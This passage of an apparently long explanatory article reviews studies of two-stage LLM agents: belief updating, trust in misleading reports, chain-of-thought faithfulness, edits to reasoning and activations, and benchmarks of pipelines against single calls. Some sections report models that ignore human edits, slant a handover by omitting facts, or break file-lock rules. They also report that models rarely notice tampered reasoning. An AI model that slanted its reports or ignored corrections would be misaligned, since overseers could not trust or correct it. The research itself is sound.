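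Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, measured such errors in seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest test, a model saw 100 flips of a biased coin one at a time, and after each flip the researchers read off the probability it gave to heads next. For a coin whose bias could equally well be anything, the correct answer is

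$$\frac{\text{heads so far} + 1}{\text{flips so far} + 2}$$

so six heads in eight flips should lead to 70%. The models generally moved in the right direction. The small ones often stayed too close to 50%, while the large ones often went too far and became almost certain of the next flip. A larger model can therefore replace too little updating with too much.

A second test resembles a two-stage agent. The models read 50 film ratings from one person, worked out which of four types of viewer the person was, and predicted how that person would rate another film. The researchers measured how far each answer was from the correct probabilities, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 100.

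| Model | Error about the type of viewer | Error about the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |

The larger models forecast the rating worse, even though they interpreted the viewer better. Their forecasts were not as poor as the scores suggest, because the measure penalises overconfidence heavily. A model that puts all its probability on four stars scores badly when the correct forecast is spread over three, four and five, even if its average is about right. The models also received only each type's average rating for each film, so they could not have known the correct spread exactly.

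Writing the inferred type into the prompt before asking for the rating improved some models' predictions, but the gains were modest and uneven. Samanta and colleagues also tried weighting the predictions by the probability the model gave each type, with largely the same results. A full set of probabilities is more useful than a single best guess only if later steps use it well. However, the researchers read the probabilities directly from the model's answer options, so the models could not reason in writing before each answer.

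Ambiguity caused the most trouble in a medical test where models sorted patients into four levels of urgency. The models identified emergencies reliably, and the larger ones also identified routine cases. But they misclassified between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases as "emergency", depending on the model. Caution might explain those errors, since missing an emergency is worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital, but it can't explain why the larger models also downgraded cases that needed observation to "routine".

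An agent's own replies can also slow its updating. In another test, models read accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum and estimated whether readers had blamed the poster. The models were slower to blame the poster when a simulated poster told them the story in conversation than when they read the same facts passively. This bias was strongest early on, before the most damaging facts came out. Larger models became less biased as those facts arrived, while smaller ones tended to stay biased. Llama 3B, for instance, reassured an apologetic poster who was at fault, and its later input included that reassurance.

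Models can also easily lose evidence from the middle of a conversation. Laban and Hayashi had models summarise documents that arrived over eight messages. In the final summaries, 20% of the citations were to documents from the last message, compared with 8% each for the second and third. Similarly, Sobotka and colleagues found that an opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover from inside models playing games.

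In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal reported that language models still generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs within a prompt. They add that models with suitable tools could already carry out complex updates. That favours the arrangement suggested earlier for the van seller's messages, in which the model judges each signal and a program combines the judgements. The program gives the fifth cue the same weight as the first, but it also multiplies any mistakes the model makes in judging the signals.

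### Believing signals meant to mislead

The Tiger's growls are unreliable but honest. Suppose the agent instead relies on an informant who hears the tiger with 85% accuracy and has a 30% chance of being a liar who always reports the opposite. A single report of "left" is then worth less:

$$0.7 \times 0.85 + 0.3 \times 0.15 = 64\%$$

A second identical report raises the belief only to 69%, because a liar would repeat the lie. However many times the informant says "left", the belief can never pass 70%, the chance that the informant is honest. An agent that treats each report as independent and 85% reliable would reach 97% after two reports and open the door.

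In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), Liu, Dalton and colleagues studied unreliable reports in a coordination game called the Stag Hunt. In the main setting, five copies of the same model each chose Stag or Hare. Choosing Hare always earned 2, while choosing Stag earned 4 if at least three players chose it and nothing otherwise. The players chose in turn and saw the earlier choices. For some players, the simulator secretly reversed the choice before anyone else saw it and had the model write a reason for the reversed choice. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

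| Players whose choices the simulator reversed | Rounds with enough Stags in the original choices | Rounds with enough Stags after the reversals |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 97% | 97% |
| Four of five | 78% | 12% |

The reversals themselves cause most of the drop in the last column. If all five players choose Stag and the simulator reverses four of those choices, only one Stag remains. The fall from 97% to 78% better reflects how the models responded, although the researchers had no matching games without reversals to compare it with.

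The experiment is also a poor test of resistance to lies. When a player's choice was reversed, the others saw the reversed choice, and it was also the move that counted in the game. Although these reports didn't match what the players had wanted to do, they matched what would happen, so believing them was the right policy. The unaffected players' probability of choosing Stag rose by about 50 percentage points as the share of visible Stag reports rose from none to all.

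Even so, they seem to have trusted the reports too little. With four of five players reversed, the unaffected player earned an average of 1.44 per round, less than the 2 it would have earned by always choosing Hare. The prompt may have contributed, because it told every player to help the group reach the best outcome. Liu and colleagues note that isolating the effect of misleading messages would require combining false reports with truthful moves, and leave that experiment for later.

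Messages can influence an agent's decisions even when they have no agreed meaning. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents exchange ten arbitrary numbers before playing one of four simple games. In single-round games, the agents' moves depended on numbers the other agent had written, but not on random numbers from a program. Across four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the messages often changed the payoffs, but not in a consistent direction. An analysis stage that must interpret every message may therefore find meaning where there is none, so its prompt should allow the answer "this message is uninformative".

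When a source might be lying, the agent needs to estimate the source's honesty as well as the fact in question. A report that later proves false then lowers the weight of everything else from that source. Discounting every report by the same amount does not do this. For example, a source that always reverses the truth is as useful as an honest one once the agent knows to reverse its reports. Evidence from elsewhere also helps more than repetition. After two reports of "left" from the doubtful informant, one growl from the left, heard directly by the agent, raises its belief in "left" from 69% to 93%, just enough to make opening the right-hand door worthwhile.

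## Does the written analysis drive the action?

An agent's written analysis usually influences its action, and models almost always act on the conclusion they state. But that conclusion may not follow from the reasoning before it, and a model has often chosen an action long before writing it down. A decision stage that receives only the analysis has to rely on it more, though the analysis may still omit the real reasons for the choice.

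Suppose the van's buyer reads an assessment that puts the chance of a bluff at 90% because the seller has named no rival buyer. The buyer may want to check that reasoning, correct it by adding the Friday deadline, or predict whether the agent will hold firm. None of this works if the agent would have held firm whatever the assessment contained. People who read agents' reasoning to look for misconduct face the same problem.

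There are three steps between what a model works out internally and what the agent does, and any of them can fail. The written analysis may leave out something the model has already decided. The stated conclusion may not follow from the analysis, as when an agent writes that a bluff is 60% likely and that it should hold firm only if that chance is at least 80%, then concludes that it should hold firm. Or the agent may conclude that it should concede and then hold firm anyway.

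### From conclusion to action

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, three language models played Texas hold'em, each against copies of itself. Some prompts asked the model to write its choice on a line marked "DECISION" and then give its move in a format the poker program could read. The researcher used two methods to identify the model's conclusion and counted how often its move contradicted that conclusion.

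| Model | Contradictions, using the marked line | Contradictions, using free text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | Too few conclusions to measure |

The free-text method searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one. Poker reasoning usually mentions several moves before settling on one, so the search often picked a move the model had only considered. This error accounted for nearly all of the apparent gap.

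Agreement this high between the marked line and the move is less impressive than it looks, because the model writes the line just before the move and only has to repeat it. Still, asking for a conclusion in a fixed format is a better way to find out what an agent is about to do than inferring it from the prose.

### From reasoning to conclusion

Most of the real failures came earlier. In another run, the models wrote their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the chance of winning at which a call breaks even), a rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than five percentage points above them, and call otherwise. The researcher compared each decision with the same kind of rule applied to a computed chance of winning, then sorted the errors by cause.

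| Cause of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Poor estimate of the chance of winning | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Correct rule, reasonable estimate, wrong conclusion | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close call | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and pot odds of 16.7%. Its rule required a raise, but it called because of the hand's "marginal strength". Someone who read the numbers and the rule would have wrongly predicted a raise.

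All but one of Haiku's 218 mistakes of this kind were on the cautious side. When the researcher told it to apply the rule mechanically, these mistakes fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, so Haiku could often follow the rule when told to. The rule probably explains part of why the mistakes were so one-sided. When there is no bet to match, the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with almost any hand, so a player can break it only by being too cautious. The rule is also crude, and calling with a 42% chance against several opponents can be good poker. Haiku may sometimes have had good reasons to depart from the rule, but in those cases the rule it had written was a poor guide to its choice.

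### Measuring the loss from not following a belief

To test the link between internal state and text, researchers have to estimate what a model has worked out before it writes. Sobotka and colleagues used probes for this and found that decoded beliefs were mostly more accurate than stated ones. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* applies probes to gpt-oss-20b in a nine-by-nine maze, where the model has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model sees the whole map at every step.

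The researchers decoded a belief $b(s)$ about the model's position, the key and the door. They also used the model's moves to infer how much it valued reaching each position. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of the position that action $a$ leads to from state $s$. The expected regret of an action is how far it falls short, on average, of the best action for each possible state:

$$\Delta = \sum_s b(s)\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

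This splits exactly into two parts, $\Delta = R + I$:

$$R = \max_{a'} \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a') - \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

$$I = \sum_s b(s)\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \max_{a'} \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a')$$

$R$, the belief-action gap, is the loss from not taking the best action given the belief. $I$, the value of perfect information, is what the agent would gain on average by learning the true state before choosing.

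In the van negotiation, suppose the agent believes there is a 60% chance that the seller is bluffing, and it holds firm. Holding firm has an expected value of −10, while conceding is worth 0. A buyer who knew the truth would hold firm only against bluffs and average +6, so the agent's expected regret is 16. A better decision stage could remove only the 10 that comes from not following the belief, because the other 6 comes from not knowing whether the seller is bluffing.

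The researchers calculated these quantities for 3,194 moves, once when the model had to move immediately and once after it had reasoned.

| Average over all moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret, $\Delta$ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Loss from not following the belief, $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information, $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

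After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its decoded belief better, even though that belief had become less certain.

Both halves of that finding depend on the estimates, however. The values inferred from immediate moves predicted only 29.2% of those moves in new positions, barely better than guessing among four directions, while the values inferred after reasoning predicted 45.2%. Poorly fitted values make moves look inconsistent, so part of the fall in $R$ may come from a better fit. The probe's accuracy in identifying the exact square also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%. The activations at the end of the model's reasoning may carry less information about the map, so the model may have been no less certain of its position.

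### When the choice settles

The researchers also interrupted the model at up to 80 points in each piece of reasoning and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, they could identify a sentence that committed to the eventual move. In all but one of these, the preference had settled before that sentence, typically 523 tokens earlier.

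The model's preferred move changed six times on average before settling, so the model didn't simply start with an answer and then justify it. In 63% of decisions, it had already mentioned a candidate move in writing by the time its preference settled. The settling point can be identified only in hindsight, because even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 90%, its preference switched again later in about 9% of cases.

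These switches rarely came from correcting a mistake about the maze. In a smaller set of decisions, the researchers asked the model six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door throughout its reasoning. The preferred move changed 682 times, but an answer went from right to wrong or wrong to right in only 14 of those cases. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still tried to move that way.

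How early a model settles on an answer depends on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning: probing its internal activations, forcing it to answer early, and having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far. On questions that mostly required recall, the first two methods could largely predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the start, well before Gemini could identify them. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Gemini's predictions then matched the other two almost exactly for DeepSeek-R1, but a gap remained for GPT-OSS. Gemini was told to name an answer only if the text pointed to one, so its delay means that the text was uninformative, not necessarily misleading.

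Models also differ in how early they settle on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that Gemma 4 26B often settled on its answer after 13–23% of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b took 43–68%. Both often then wrote sentences questioning or rechecking the answer, with little effect on it. A reader could easily mistake these sentences for real doubt.

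To test which part of the reasoning mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the settling point, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the later numbers. The early reasoning clearly affected the answer, though the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because the runs with early changes also left out the later reasoning, while the runs with late changes kept the earlier reasoning intact.

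### Changing the text, changing the activations

To test the influence of reasoning more directly, the researchers combined the map from one maze decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different move. When forced to choose, the model assigned an average probability of 60–67% to the move that matched the substituted reasoning, compared with 13–17% for the move it had originally made on that map.

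A single added sentence could have much the same effect. The researchers inserted a claim that the model's second choice was "the correct move here". If the model had given its original move a probability below 70%, it always switched to the inserted move. At 95% or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time. This is strong evidence that conclusions in the text drive actions, but weaker evidence that analysis does, because the inserted sentence named a move and gave no new fact about the maze. The model also had to answer immediately, with no chance to reconsider.

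Editing the activations had much less effect. Pushing them towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases.

Other experiments have had more success editing activations, so the maze result probably reflects those particular edits more than the role of internal beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave three open models questions that set a known fact against a false claim, such as that New York is the capital of France. Strengthening the internal representation of one answer steered the final answer in 66.7–85.4% of cases. *VERS* (2026) describes a similar effect on written reasoning. A small edit meant to add doubt raised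 the share of next paragraphs that opened with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%, while the share was 6.5% with a random edit of the same size. Internal states can therefore affect both the written reasoning and the final answer.

Experiments that edit a model's reasoning could mislead if the model detected the edits and behaved differently. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four large open models. The models did only slightly better than guessing when warned that their reasoning might have been edited, and no better than guessing without a warning. They often failed to detect even the removal of the second half of their reasoning. This makes the editing experiments more believable, but it also suggests that a decision stage would seldom detect a corrupted analysis. The study could not include leading closed models because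 their developers don't let outsiders insert reasoning.

### Correcting a fact may not correct the action

People who supervise an agent are more likely to correct a fact in its analysis than to replace all of it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested this kind of correction with a small file-management task. The agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. It occasionally received a message that a file's lock had changed, without the new setting. It could always work out the current setting from the full history in its prompt.

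The researchers first varied the text placed before two small open models' next command and compared what the models did. The table shows how often an attempt to move or delete a file broke the rule against touching locked files.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Meaningless filler | 47% | 40% |
| Accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
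| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

An accurate table is the best output an analysis stage could produce for this task, yet the models still often moved files listed as locked. With the table, they also attempted about twice as many moves, so the total number of violations did not fall. As in Sobotka and colleagues' games, the models had no chance to reason before acting, so a decision stage that can reason might use the table much better.

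Mouseli and Moayedi then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Using its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. When they instead supplied the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as often as it moved the unlocked one. But editing only the sentences about the lock changed the move in just one pair. The model evidently followed the plan in the text more than the facts that should have justified it.

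If the van's buyer adds the deadline to a finished assessment, the agent may therefore still follow an old sentence advising it to hold firm. It is safer to correct the fact, delete everything that depended on it and have the model rewrite that part. Even this may not be enough, since *Answer Engineering* (2026) describes models that kept returning to an early diagnosis after researchers had edited their reasoning to make them work through the steps.

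Notes can also go out of date. When a note correctly described a file as unlocked and a later message announced a change, Qwen3-8B without reasoning moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 without the note. Reasoning before the command reduced the errors with the note only to 21. An agent that reuses an old assessment needs to check whether anything has changed since.

### When the decision stage can bypass the analysis

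Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested edited handovers on twelve open models from 2024 and 2025, with reasoning switched off. They chose four tasks in which the handover fully determines the right decision. In one, the model marks a chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false criteria, each worth a fixed number of points, so changing a criterion from true to false should lower the score by a known amount.

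In the fact-checking task, the models' verdicts matched their own checklists about 70% of the time on average, but matched both the original and the edited checklist in only about 46% of cases. The most extreme result came from a task that involved tracing a short program step by step. Qwen3-235B's answer agreed with its own trace 74% of the time, but with both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time, apparently because it could work out the answer from the program, which remained in the prompt.

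A decision stage that can see the evidence can catch mistakes in the analysis, but it can also ignore a person's corrections to the analysis. Telling the models to treat the handover as the highest authority had mixed effects. With that instruction, Qwen3-8B followed edits more often when marking chemistry but less often when checking facts.

Somov and colleagues had much more success when they asked the model to pass its handover to a program that computed the decision. In most cases, this nearly eliminated the gap between how often the decision matched the model's own handover and how often it also followed an edited one, because the model only had to copy the handover correctly.

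The models were generally more likely to follow an edit that introduced a mistake than one that removed a mistake, which is discouraging for human oversight. However, the researchers could test corrections only on questions the model had originally got wrong, and those were probably harder.

Agents in games can ignore a supplied belief too. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) reports that agents followed the belief's top recommendation in only about one in five relevant decisions. Firmer instructions raised agreement only from 25% to 28% in a comparison of 80 games per version, and did not clearly increase wins. The agents were not always wrong to ignore the recommendation, because the belief often barely favoured one player over another.

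### What a hard split changes

If the decision stage receives the task instructions and the handover but none of the original signals, the seller's messages can affect the decision only through the handover. The van's buyer can therefore see everything the decision stage received about those messages. Changing the handover also becomes a clean test of whether it drives the action, because the decision stage has no original evidence to contradict the change.

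The decision stage can still ignore the analysis and follow a bias, such as choosing the option labelled A. But strong models seem to use the analysis well when they can reason, as GPT-5.5 did in Sun and colleagues' classification test. A decision stage that reasons also produces a second text, which may omit or misapply something, so a supervisor needs to read both.

Even with a hard split, the model may decide to hold firm while reading the seller's messages, then write an assessment that supports that choice. Singh and colleagues ban plans, recommendations and phrases such as "I should", which keeps the preferred action out of the handover, but a model can still favour an action through its choice of facts. For example, an assessment that mentions the two-month-old advertisement but omits the deadline makes no recommendation, yet it leads the decision stage to hold firm.

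*RFEval* (2026) therefore counts reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent with the answer and changing the reasoning has an effect. The slanted van assessment could pass both tests, because holding firm follows from it and adding the deadline to it would change the decision.

To find the slant, a builder can change the incentives instead, running the analysis stage twice on the same messages, once with payoffs that favour holding firm and once with payoffs that favour conceding. The evidence about the seller is identical, so the estimated probability of a bluff should differ only by random variation. The small models in Yamin and colleagues' study failed a similar test. The builder should also compare the evidence listed in each run, because a deadline that appears in only one suggests that the preferred action affected what the model reported.

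## How can one tell whether two stages beat a single call?

A fair test compares the two-stage agent with a single-call agent that has equally good instructions and is allowed as much reasoning and as many attempts. A before-and-after comparison controls for none of these factors, so any improvement may come from them rather than from separating the stages.

In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on 500 school maths problems in July 2026. It solved 75.0% when asked directly and 86.2% when a second call checked the first. The first call alone scored 85.4%, so nearly all of the gain came before the second call. The first call's prompt differed from the direct one and drew out longer answers. The second call corrected five answers and spoiled one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

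On 164 programming problems, the second call fixed four programs and broke 51, lowering the score from 95.1% to 66.5%. Its prompt required a final program every time, so the model rewrote code that already worked. Without that requirement, a second call fixed two programs and broke none. The same study also tested a five-role pipeline, which solved 82.0% of the maths problems using over seven times as many tokens as the two calls. When the roles had to pass each other JSON, a structured data format, the pipeline solved only 45.0% of a 200-problem sample.

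A pipeline that retries can also beat a single call without reasoning any better. Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Size*, put Gemma4 E2B, a small Google model, in a pipeline that plans, acts, checks the result and retries. The model completed 20 of 21 tasks, compared with 16 on its own. On three of the four extra tasks, the model alone had run out of time, and the pipeline tried again. Without the planning stage, the pipeline failed one more task, a summary with a length limit, which the model had completed on its own. The same pipeline lowered Qwen3.5 2B's score from 20 tasks to 18. Each task ran only once, and the pipeline took two to three times as much computing.

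### Six versions of one agent

A builder can separate these effects by running six versions of the agent on the same game. The scores below are invented percentages of games won.

| Version | What determines the action | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | The model sees the raw signals and cannot reason first | 52 |
| One reasoning call | The model sees the raw signals and has the same token budget as two calls | 61 |
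| Two calls, signals kept | The second call sees the analysis and the raw signals | 62 |
| Two calls, analysis only | The second call sees only the analysis | 55 |
| True belief supplied | The second call sees the raw signals and the correct probabilities in place of the analysis | 70 |
| Computed choice | Code picks the best response to the probabilities in the agent's own analysis | 74 |

A test that compared only an immediate answer with two calls would show a gain of 10 points, from 52 to 62. But a single call that reasons before answering scores 61, so 9 of those points come from the reasoning and 1 from splitting the work into two calls. Hiding the raw signals from the second call lowers the score by 7 points, to 55, so the analysis must be leaving out something useful.

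The last two versions show that the two-call agent that keeps the signals would gain 8 points from correct probabilities and 12 from acting properly on its own probabilities, so this builder should work on the decision stage first. The two gains may overlap, so the builder can't add them together. A reference policy limited to the agent's information, like the one in *STOCKTAKE*, would show how much both improvements could achieve together.

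The true belief must be the correct probabilities given the agent's observations. Supplying the opponent's actual card would measure the benefit of information the agent should not have. The computed choice should use the analysis stage's written belief, rather than the decoded belief that Sobotka and colleagues used in their matrix games.

### Matching the budget

*PACE* lists six resources that an "equal budget" could refer to: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. A builder can rarely equalise all six, so *PACE* proposes choosing which ones to match before seeing any results. Under its rule, the builder can credit the two-stage design with a gain only if the single-call design used at least as much of the chosen resources. The builder can rule out a gain if a single-call design did as well while using no more of them.

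The result depends heavily on the baseline. *PACE* reviewed nine studies of systems in which several model calls exchange messages. In 123 comparisons, such a system beat a single answer and the same study also reported a baseline that pooled several independent answers. Against that stronger baseline, 53 of the 123 wins disappeared. In one study, single answers averaged 67.0%, a debate among five copies of the model scored 71.5%, and a vote among the copies before they debated scored 74.7%. Most of these systems debate or vote, and six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the share of wins that disappear may be different for analyse-then-decide agents.

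Builders also need to measure how many tokens each design uses. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) found that models wrote many more tokens per move when simple games such as tic-tac-toe were presented in disguised wording, although their moves were about as good. GPT-5 nano, one of the small models, used the most tokens. Two designs with the same token limit may therefore do different amounts of reasoning.

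In a game with many turns, the single-call agent should also keep its earlier reasoning. *Reason to Play* (2026) removed earlier reasoning from the prompts of eight reasoning models, leaving only past observations and actions. DeepSeek V3.2 then solved 18% of game levels, down from 65%. If the software discards the single-call agent's reasoning after each turn but saves the two-stage agent's beliefs, the comparison will overstate the benefit of splitting.

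### How many games are enough?

If an agent wins a proportion $p$ of $n$ games, the standard error of its win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A win rate near 50% over 200 games has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The difference in win rate between two agents that each play 200 separate games has a standard error of about 5 points. In the invented case, the 12-point gain from computing the choice is probably real, but the 7-point loss from hiding the signals could be chance. Detecting the 1-point gain from separation would take around 20,000 games per version.

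Both designs should play the same seeds, because otherwise one may win more by getting better cards. A seed is the number that starts a game's random generator, so two games with the same seed begin with the same cards. Suppose two designs get the same result on 180 of 200 shared deals, the first alone wins 14, and the second alone wins 6. The first leads by 4 percentage points, and the standard error of that lead is only 2.2 points.

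*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* used 200 shared seeds to test supplied beliefs in Werewolf, where six players try to identify three secret werewolves. All the players were copies of DeepSeek's chat model. When every player received probabilities for the others' roles, the six won 39.0% of games, up from 20.5%. The result changed in their favour on 58 seeds and against them on 21. Pairing the games by seed reduced the standard error only slightly, from about 4.5 points to 4.2, probably because games with the same start soon diverge.

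An improvement this large is unlikely to be luck, but the probabilities may not have helped by giving the players better information. In separate sets of 150 games, the win rate of the six players opposing the werewolves rose to 25.3% when only they received the probabilities, and to 31.3% when only the werewolves did. If better information were the cause, giving it to the werewolves should have lowered their opponents' win rate.

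A useful extra version would therefore supply an irrelevant belief, such as one from another game. *PACE* ran a similar check with Llama 3.1 8B. Five copies each saw part of the evidence and debated which of four answers was right. They scored 18.2%, compared with 7.7% when they voted without debating. But copies that received messages about unrelated questions scored 24.8%, about the same as guessing, though they also used more tokens. One call with all the evidence scored 92.5%.

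### What fairer comparisons have found

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela gave single calls and pipelines the same limit on reasoning tokens. The questions required chaining several facts, and the models included Qwen3-30B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 1,000 reasoning tokens, a single call averaged 41.8%, and a pipeline that planned the steps and solved them in separate calls averaged 37.9%. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were 42.6% and 38.7%. The pipeline led only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

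The researchers also tried to get the benefit of analysis within one call, using a prompt that asked the model to identify ambiguities, compare interpretations and choose one before answering. This helped the Gemini models on the harder questions but generally not the open models. The pipeline became the better choice when the researchers replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, so using two stages may help when relevant information is hard to pick out.

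Splitting has a better chance of helping on long tasks. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) had gpt-oss-20b track an account balance through a list of transactions, some of which referred back to amounts from up to 12 steps earlier. They compared a single continuous conversation with a version that started a new conversation every five transactions, with a short note from the previous conversation. Both versions got the same 100 lists at each length and the same token limit per step.

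| Transactions | Correct final balance, one conversation | Correct final balance, fresh conversations | Tokens written, one against fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% | 806 against 1,611 |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 2,873 against 4,797 |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 10,046 against 10,195 |

The single conversation's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens in context to 71% with over 36,000. Anchan and Sen conclude that splitting the task helps once a shorter context prevents more errors than the handover causes. They estimate that this happens at about 10 transactions here, though they tested nothing shorter than 20. They split the task by time instead of separating interpretation from action, and ran the model at its lowest reasoning setting. Their result is still good evidence for replacing a long history with a short record.

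*Second Thought* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested separate analysis with three newer reasoning models on coding and computer tasks. While the agent waited for an action's result, four extra calls checked its assumptions, recalled earlier constraints and prepared alternatives. For two of the models, the researchers could also force the agent to spend the same number of extra tokens on its ordinary reasoning. Separate analysis beat longer reasoning in all four comparisons, by 2 to 6 percentage points. Each lead amounts to only two to five tasks, and making a model continue past the point where it would normally stop may be a poor use of the extra tokens. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that separation can improve results beyond the effect of using more tokens.

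### Has built-in reasoning absorbed the benefit?

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (November 2026) examined a model's reasoning from 250 repeated games. Most of it already followed the order of a two-stage agent, with the model reviewing the history, forming a view of its opponent and then calculating payoffs. This worked less well when the opponent's behaviour was ambiguous. The model then spent much of its reasoning recapping the history, and it sometimes abandoned a correct belief in a late rush to decide. A separate analysis stage might help most in those games.

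The benefit seems to shrink when a model has few errors to fix. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had strong models design procedures for weaker ones. Over 72 runs, the procedures helped most when the weaker model made correctable mistakes. Stronger models had less to gain and more correct behaviour that a procedure could disrupt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 likewise gained little from a supplied belief on household tasks it could already do.

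But capability alone doesn't predict which models benefit. In *WybeCoder* (2026), splitting programming problems into smaller goals helped Gemini 3 but hurt Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three agent designs on questions that require web searches and files. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% when it wrote a plan before acting and 69% when it mixed reasoning with action. GPT-5.5 gained only about 6 points from the best design. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable, Claude Opus 4.7, gained the most on those questions once Starace excluded technical failures. However, the mixed design had different tools, which may explain part of the gap. All the models also ran with built-in reasoning switched off, so the study can't show whether that reasoning would have closed the gap.

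*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) ran GPT-5.6-sol at maximum reasoning effort on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 and found that average scores still depended on which procedure the model was given. Earlier work by the same researchers found that a better model or more reasoning often mattered more than the choice of procedure. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some benefit to remain. It shows that a model able to carry out every step of a procedure may still be unable to carry out the whole procedure in one go. Whether it can learn to do so depends on its size, the number of reasoning steps it can take and the complexity of the procedure.

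Built-in reasoning therefore probably already provides much of the benefit of a separate analysis stage on short, clear tasks, and less of it on long or ambiguous ones. These studies mostly concern procedures in general, so a builder still has to test the particular split between analysis and decision.

### Time and money

The number of tokens a second call adds depends largely on its input. Suppose the history is 10,000 tokens long and the analysis is 300. A single call processes 10,000 input tokens. Two calls process 20,300 if the second receives both the history and the analysis, or 10,300 if it receives only the analysis. Replacing the history can save far more over a long task. At 100 transactions, Anchan and Sen's single conversation processed about 2 million tokens per list, because it reprocessed its growing history at every step, while the fresh conversations processed about 200,000.

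Running the analysis during idle time can make an agent faster but more expensive. In a timed test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the parallel calls that Sun and colleagues added cut the median time per coding task from 257 seconds to 229. They also raised the cost per task by 66% to 182%, depending on the model, mainly because each extra call processed the history again. Keeping only the most useful of the four calls reduced the increase to 16% to 36%.

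Running calls in sequence slowed Prajapati and Mohite's model. It took 4.7 seconds per maths problem with one call, 6.5 with two calls and 30.4 with five roles. But a plan can save time if it prevents wasted actions. On Starace's harder questions, agents that planned first averaged 93 seconds and about six tool calls, while agents using the mixed design averaged 151 seconds and 22 tool calls.

An agent can skip lengthy analysis on some turns. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) trained agents to do this, and removing a key part of the training signal raised the agents' reasoning on a shopping benchmark from 535 tokens to 2,670. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) trained a small model to judge when to stop reasoning and act in games that continue while the agent thinks. Its play worsened less than that of other methods as the available time shrank. A two-stage agent could similarly run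 its analysis stage only when a new signal arrives.

### Keep, change or drop the split

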